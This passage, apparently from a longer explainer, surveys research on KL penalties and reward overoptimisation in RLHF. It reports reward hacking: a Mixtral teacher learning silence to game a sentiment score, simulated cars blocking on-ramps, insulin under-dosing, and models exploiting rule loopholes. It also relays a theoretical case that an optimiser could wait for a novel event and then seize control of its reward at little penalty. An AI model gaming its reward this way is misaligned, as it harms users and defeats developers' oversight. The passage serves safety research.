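Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors offset that rise. (This β is not the weight of a KL penalty.) If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at 4 nats and is back to its starting level by 16. With α still 1 and β at 0.4, the reinforcement-learning score peaks at about 20 nats and returns to its starting level at about 148. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

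Gao and colleagues also trained models with KL penalties of different strengths. At any distance from the starting model, the true score was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping early. It also raised the measured score at each distance, which widened the gap between the measured and true scores. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

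In later experiments, models trained with a KL penalty often end up better than models trained without one. This is compatible with the earlier result, because stopping near the peak is better than training far past it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model.

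The safe distance depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the true improvement is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of answers that suit a given question. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the learner can at best pick the finest of those. Beyond about log(pM) nats, moving further brings no guaranteed benefit and risks overoptimisation. Doubling the data extends the useful distance by only 0.7 nats.

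In the experiments, where a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people, the best achievable score grew roughly with the square root of log M as the data increased from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. By the formula, this 500-fold increase adds about 6 nats. The experiments involved only selecting among sampled answers, without training a language model. This limit comes from missing information, since new comparisons would slowly raise it.

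### Simple behaviour that no person would show

Even if the penalty keeps a system at exactly the right distance from the reference model, it protects only if that model accurately predicts what people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a capable system could exploit the difference between people and a model of them.

The penalty can fail because KL divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. Suppose people never take a certain action, but an imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence of people from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator is excellent by the usual training measure. A system that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people. Even a system that takes the action every time has a divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator.

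Cohen and colleagues study an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Their argument has five steps:

1. The imitator has seen a limited amount of behaviour, so in a new situation it cannot rule out that people would act strangely.
2. It gives simple strange behaviour more probability than complicated strange behaviour, because simple behaviour takes a shorter program to describe.
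3. Maximising a reward is simple in this sense. A short program can search through possible plans and pick the one that scores highest, even if the plan itself is intricate.
4. One possible explanation of the data is therefore that people behave normally until some new event happens, and maximise the reward from then on. Until the event, this predicts exactly what the normal explanation predicts, so no data count against it.
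5. The optimiser can wait for the event and then act as this explanation predicts. The penalty is small because the imitator considered the behaviour possible all along.

If the extra instructions take 20 bits, for example, the imitator assigns this kind of explanation at least about a millionth of its total probability. Acting on it then incurs a penalty of at most about 14 nats, however long the behaviour continues. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent relies on a similar pair of explanations that agree until an event happens, but in that case the possibility of disaster makes the agent cautious. Here, the possibility of strange human behaviour keeps the penalty small.

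Theorem 1 applies to any reward and any event that has not happened before. Once the event happens, some policy gets as close as desired to the maximum reward while its divergence from the imitator stays below a limit. That limit depends on a small constant and the lengths of three programs, which compute the reward, recognise the event, and specify how much reward to aim for. It does not depend on how safely the human demonstrators behaved.

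More human data helps little. It makes the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but the optimiser needs only one simple event that is still unfamiliar. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. So developers cannot allow a much larger divergence just because they have trained the imitator on more data. The paper compares this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

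The theorem proves that such a policy exists but doesn't show that training would find it. The policy is dangerous only if getting a near-maximal reward requires something harmful, such as seizing control of the reward. The argument assumes this, though Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work that makes it plausible for very capable systems.

### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The model they trained played a teacher, and unchanged Mixtral served as both the student and the reference model. After each student reply, another program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

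An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. Either the teacher found a rewarding strategy and the reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the teacher learned nothing. The researchers instead built a policy whose total divergence over a conversation could not exceed a fixed limit, and tested limits of 10 and 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation and so increased its reward. It used much of its budget at the start, and staying silent after that used little more. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same behaviour but could not always keep it up.

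Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of conversations. It rated the untrained teacher above the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of comparisons and above the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat teacher above the 20-nat teacher in 82.3%.

A divergence of 10 nats is enough to make a 1-in-22,000 behaviour certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. Nobody measured the real frequency, but if they are right, the trained teacher diverged more from real people than from the learned model of them.

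Lengthening the conversation under the same total limit left empty replies about equally common at 10 nats and made them more common at 20 nats. A small average divergence per token is therefore not reassuring in a long conversation, since the system can diverge once to change its behaviour and then continue with almost no further divergence.

The outcome was bad rather than catastrophic, and both Mixtral and the training were too weak to show the full failure. The paper acknowledges that the experiment did not test whether reward-maximising plans tend to be simple. Silence was probably close to the best strategy for this reward, but it was simple for other reasons. The theorem concerns an imitator that no computer could run. The experiment does support the other main step of the argument, that an optimiser can, with little penalty, amplify simple behaviour that its human-trained model rarely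 shows.

### When rare errors are enormous

A penalty can also fail with a perfect reference model if the reward contains a few enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards with *heavy-tailed* errors, where extreme values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve.

Suppose the chance that a reward model overrates an answer by more than x is 1/x². It overrates about one answer in a million by more than 1,000, and it overrates those answers by 2,000 on average. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average measured reward by about 20, and its KL divergence from the learned model of humans is 0.08 nats. The policy could instead choose answers overrated by more than a million, which make up one in a trillion. Giving those answers once in 100,000 attempts also adds about 20, with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats.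 The rest of the time the policy behaves as before, so its measured reward rises while its usefulness stays the same. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, as they are here, the measured reward can rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty instead leads to ever greater true quality, provided that quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added only 0.026 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of more than 13 nats.

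This makes the most extreme failure unlikely with those reward models. Kwa and colleagues warn that future rewards may have heavier tails and that errors are probably not independent of quality. A reward with an upper limit, such as a checker's 0 or 1, rules out the heavy-tailed failure but can still be wrong. The silent teacher's reward for each reply was at most 1.

### A penalty that measures uncertainty

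The chi-squared divergence, χ², is like KL divergence without the logarithm. It averages how many times more likely each answer has become and subtracts 1. If the trained model always does something that the reference model does once in 10,000 attempts, the penalty is 9.2 under KL and 9,999 under χ².

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes χ² a true form of pessimism. It proves that, ignoring constants, a reward model's average error on a new policy's answers is at most its error on the reference model's answers multiplied by √(1 + χ²). The count-based penalty at the junction is based on the same quantity. Suppose a policy always takes one action, which appears n times in the record. Dividing √(1 + χ²) by the square root of the number of recorded turns then gives exactly 1/√n, whereas KL divergence has no such link to the number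 of examples.

In a version of their example, a reference model gives an acceptable answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two unusual answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, once in 20,000 attempts. All its other answers are worth 0. If developers collect 10,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither unusual answer appears in them. The reward model may then rank the unusual answer worth 0 above the one worth 1.

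| Penalty, with a weight of 0.05 | Share of acceptable answer | Share of bad unusual answer | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, untrained | 50% | 0.005% | 0.25 |
| KL | 31% | 69% | 0.16 |
| KL and χ² combined | 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.50 |

With the KL penalty, training makes the model worse than at the start. Doubling the KL weight to 0.1 would solve this problem, but Huang and colleagues construct a harder one in which no KL weight works well. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO to add a χ² penalty. If its assumptions hold, a well-chosen weight lets it compete with any policy that the data cover well.

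The χ² penalty also restricts good answers that are unusual. Even if the reward model had correctly identified the good unusual answer, the combined penalty would still have held it to about 0.05%. If the penalty's weight is fixed, this restriction remains however much data developers collect. The theory allows them to reduce the weight roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows, but they have to choose to do so.

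Huang and colleagues tested both methods on summarising online posts, using a model with about 1 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summaries to a baseline.

| Penalty weight | Passes through the data | DPO (KL) | χPO (KL and χ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

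DPO and χPO performed about equally in the standard setup (first row). When training ran longer or the penalty was weaker, DPO collapsed but χPO did not. Neither method's best result improved with the weaker penalty, so these tests show no sign that the penalty was preventing a better model. The researchers call the tests preliminary.

### Small changes that add up

Penalties on actions can miss harm that builds up over time. For example, if the reward for a system that controls a diabetic patient's insulin puts too much weight on saving money, the system can give slightly less insulin each time than the usual policy does. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's blood sugar eventually moves far outside the healthy range.

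Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalise differences in the states a policy visits, as well as its actions. They start with a measured reward that correlates with the true one under some trusted base policy. *Reward hacking*, in their definition, occurs when optimising the measured reward makes the true reward lower than the base policy's. If r is the correlation, they prove that

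true gain ≥ (1/r) · [measured gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

where χ² compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, and each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. With a correlation of 0.8, a measured gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² rises to 4, the formula no longer guarantees any gain. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can offer a similar guarantee.

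The table shows the true reward in four tests. Higher is better, so for the first three a number closer to zero is better.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
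| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, every system hacked its reward. In the traffic task, the measured reward was average speed, and self-driving cars learned to block motorway on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway could go faster. In the insulin task, the penalty on actions prevented disaster but also prevented any improvement, while the penalty on states and actions closed most of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task, all the penalised policies performed far below what was possible.

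Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty at the strength that scored best on the true reward, which a designer would not normally know. For the chatbot, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent because each attempt is a single reply. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter when language models hold long conversations or use tools, because early actions then affect later states.

### Experiments since 2025

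Recent experiments suggest that a better reward can reduce the need for a KL penalty, which keeps a language model close to its starting point. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to give lower scores to answers it might overrate. The KL penalty made the language model much better when it was trained with an ordinary reward model, but worse when it was trained with the pessimistic one.

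Another alternative is gradient regularisation, which steers training towards settings where small changes to the model have little effect on its reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared it with no penalty, a fixed KL penalty, and a KL penalty with periodic resets of the reference model. The fixed penalty worked reasonably well. Gradient regularisation usually worked best, although resets did slightly better with the most accurate reward model. The language models tested had only 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

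*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied training with a checker that accepts some wrong answers. In one setting, training reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Raising the weight on the KL penalty to 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty preserves the starting model's mix of right and wrong answers among those accepted, so it helps only if that mix is better than the one training would produce.

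A KL penalty may also do little against a persistent search for loopholes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models searched systems of rules for loopholes, and a KL penalty changed their search only marginally. The models kept adapting as long as the rules left some reward to exploit.

Developers can also penalise the unwanted behaviour itself. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), one language model examined another's answers during training and wrote penalties for recurring faults that the reward model seemed to favour. In clinical counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training and gave better results on outside tests than using the reward model alone. The method allows improvements far from the starting model, but it depends on the examining model detecting what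 is wrong.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but changing the reference model. Their replacement is the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which keeps the most probable of many possible models of the demonstrator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of those remaining models gives it. With the leftover probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do.

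For example, suppose it keeps two models of a driver.

| | Brake | Steer left | Steer right | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model (90% belief) | 80% | 20% | 0% | – |
| Second model (10% belief) | 70% | 25% | 5% | – |
| Ordinary imitator | 79% | 20.5% | 0.5% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 70% | 20% | 0% | 10% |

An optimiser could steer right every time with a KL divergence of 5.3 nats from the ordinary imitator, but its divergence from the pessimistic one would be infinite. In general, if the models the pessimistic imitator keeps include the true model of the demonstrator, it never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, so it will never do anything the demonstrator would never do.

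The imitator keeps a model if the model's probability is at least a chosen number α times the combined probability of that model and all more probable ones. If the imitator initially gives the true model probability w, the chance that it always keeps that model is at least 1 − α/w. Setting α to a hundredth of w therefore makes this chance at least 99%, but designers have to estimate w.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become rare in the long run. In a small simulation, the imitator replaced a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. It started with about half a million models of the agent and asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client left. The theorem's own limit is far looser. It is above 10⁵⁰ for this example if all the models start out equally likely, so in practice it can't be used to predict how soon the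 requests will stop.

The guarantee also assumes that the true demonstrator is among the models considered, which the researchers call infeasible in many settings. It covers only what the demonstrator would never or almost never do. With a limit of 20 nats, an optimiser could still routinely make a mistake that a person would make once in 485 million times.

Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of the pessimistic imitator for large language models. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the set of probable models, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the trained models might all miss the same possibility. There may also be no policy close enough to the pessimistic imitator, in which case the optimiser must be free to refuse to act and a person must choose for it.

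Cohen, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that any KL penalty strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could limit how far a system surpasses people. Their stated goal is "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", and they say they have no plan for reaching the highest levels. A system under this penalty could still become more reliable than its demonstrators, but it could never take even a harmless action that none of them would take.
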